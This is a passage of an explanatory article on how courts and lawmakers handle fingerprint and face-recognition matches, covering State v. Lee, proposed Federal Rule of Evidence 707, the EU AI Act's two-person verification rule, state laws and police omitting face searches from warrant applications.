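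Different rules apply when the match itself is the evidence at trial. In *State v. Lee*, also decided in June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court considered two burglaries of a restaurant in 2018. Police lifted one mark from a pizza oven and four from a cash register, and a database search led to French G. Lee. An examiner then attributed all five marks to him. Ankney reports that nothing else connected Lee to the burglaries and that he received a six-year sentence.

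Lee had tried to exclude the fingerprints before trial, relying on the critical reports by the National Academy of Sciences and PCAST. The trial judge refused without a hearing, because New Jersey courts had accepted fingerprints for nearly a century and federal courts still did. But New Jersey had changed its test in 2023. Judges used to ask mainly whether experts generally accepted a method. They now have to consider its reliability, including how researchers have tested it and how often it gives wrong answers.

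The Supreme Court held that a long history of acceptance could not replace that assessment. All four federal appeals rulings that prosecutors cited were older than the PCAST report, so those courts could not have weighed its error rates. Lawyers on both sides had agreed that no hearing was necessary, but the court said the judge still had a duty to examine the evidence.

The court appointed a special adjudicator to hear experts and report back. It did not decide whether fingerprint evidence is reliable, and it left Lee's conviction in place for now. If the court eventually finds the evidence unreliable, the conviction cannot stand. The court also asked what limits should apply if the evidence is admissible, and whether judges should give jurors new instructions. The hearing could lead to a rule that examiners must state an error rate, though nothing requires them to yet.

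The adjudicator must decide which figure fits the case. Lee cited PCAST's rates of 1 in 306 and 1 in 18, which are upper bounds from tests of single comparisons. If several of the marks came from different fingers and separate searches each led to Lee, a coincidence would be far less likely than either figure implies. If one examiner formed an opinion on the first mark and let it influence how they read the others, the five conclusions together would provide much less evidence.

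Unlike a fingerprint examiner, a machine cannot be cross-examined. The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 covered machine output that a party offers without an expert, such as a face match that a detective shows the jury but cannot explain. This output would have to meet Rule 702, the standard for expert testimony, if a human witness giving the same opinion would have to meet it. Rule 702 requires enough data, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. The proposal exempted "simple scientific instruments".

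Supporters of the proposed rule saw a loophole, because a lawyer could avoid the tests for expert evidence by leaving the expert out. The Justice Department opposed the rule as unnecessary, since judges can already exclude unreliable evidence. Others worried that setting out conditions for machine evidence without an expert might encourage lawyers to offer more of it, contrary to the drafters' intention. The other side would then have nobody to question about the software. The exemption for simple instruments was also vague, because the proposal did not define the term.

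The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence published proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 and decided in May 2026 not to advance it. Judges must still use the existing rules, one of which lets a party authenticate a machine's output by showing that the process produces an accurate result. Rule 707 would have done little about wrongful arrests, because the federal rules of evidence, apart from those on privilege, do not apply when a judge decides whether to issue a warrant.

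### Europe's two-person rule

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act regulates biometric searches before a case reaches trial. For remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for an unknown face, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks, such as those at a passport gate.

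The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match is most likely to get someone detained or stopped at a border in these areas, so the protection depends heavily on what national governments decide.

The rule was due to take effect on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027.

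An experiment by Edakoth and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a second reviewer helps. Their untrained reviewers wrongly accepted 21% of the most convincing false matches and correctly accepted 67% of the true ones. If two such reviewers made their mistakes independently, both would accept about 4% of the false matches and 45% of the true ones, so more than half the true matches would fail the check. The likelihood ratio of their agreement would be about 10, up from about 3 for one reviewer. But people tend to find the same faces hard, so the real benefit would be smaller.

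"Separately" also does not clearly require the second reviewer to work blind. The act's introductory notes allow one of the two people to be the operator who ran the search, and suggest that an automatic log entry for each verification could be enough. An agency might comply even if the second reviewer knew the first one's answer, as the FBI's verifier did in the Mayfield case.

Other parts of the act, also postponed, address corroboration and uncertainty more directly. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a face search run after the event. The software's supplier must also tell the agency how accurate the system is and which foreseeable conditions could affect that accuracy. This is closer to a statement of uncertainty than anything the American rulings require, but the supplier does not have to attach the information to each result or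 send it to a judge.

### State laws

Several American states have passed similar limits. Washington's 2020 law bars police from using a face search result as the sole basis for probable cause and requires them to tell a defendant about the search before trial. Such a law would have stopped an arrest like the one Osorio describes. It might not have stopped Woodruff's, because police also had the victim's choice as evidence.

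In 2022, Virginia took a different approach with a law that barred police from citing a match in an affidavit to establish probable cause but allowed defendants to use one as evidence of innocence. This keeps misleading percentages from the judge, but it can also hide that police found a suspect through a face search. A judge who doesn't know that has no reason to discount the line-up that followed.

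New Jersey's legislature faces the same choice. ID Tech reported in November 2026 that a committee had advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants and that lawmakers were still considering it. If the bill only stops officers from citing a match, it could have the same drawback as Virginia's law. Officers should have to disclose the search and support the warrant application with other evidence.

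A state can also try to control the software's accuracy. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy for police permits only algorithms that NIST has evaluated. It calls for a minimum accuracy in all demographic groups but leaves the percentage for each agency to fill in. The policy would need two figures instead of one, the false positive rate and the false negative rate, both measured at the threshold and gallery size the agency uses.

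### Leads that never reach a courtroom

Most of these protections apply only after police have charged somebody, and some apply only at trial. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Dillon, Lipps, Richardson and Osorio before a jury heard about a match. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so even defendants whose cases go further seldom reach a hearing on whether the evidence is reliable. People whom police question and release may never find out that police found them through a search.

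Police can also leave the search out of the file. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes how a report may mention only a review of footage and "subsequent investigation", even though an algorithm supplied the lead. The defence then sees later evidence that looks sound by itself, such as a car or a confession. A defendant cannot ask for a candidate list if he doesn't know one exists. The ruling in Miles's case helps only if the officer's report mentions the search, as it did there.

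According to the ACLU of Ohio, Cleveland police in the murder case *State v. Tolbert* applied for a warrant to search Tolbert's home without telling the judge that they were relying on face recognition. The software company, Clearview AI, includes a disclaimer with its results that they are not a reliable identification, but the judge had no reason to know about it. After the omission came to light, the trial judge suppressed the evidence police had found in the home because the warrant was invalid.

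Prosecutors appealed, and the case was still in dispute in April 2026. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' brief in *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026) cites the study by Bhatta and colleagues on how blur and low resolution affect face searches. The first judge could have used that evidence when deciding whether to issue the warrant.

Suppression can keep genuine evidence of a murder from a jury. It also protects only people against whom police have found something. When officers search an innocent lookalike's home and find nothing, there is no evidence to exclude and usually no hearing at which anyone would ask how they chose the address.
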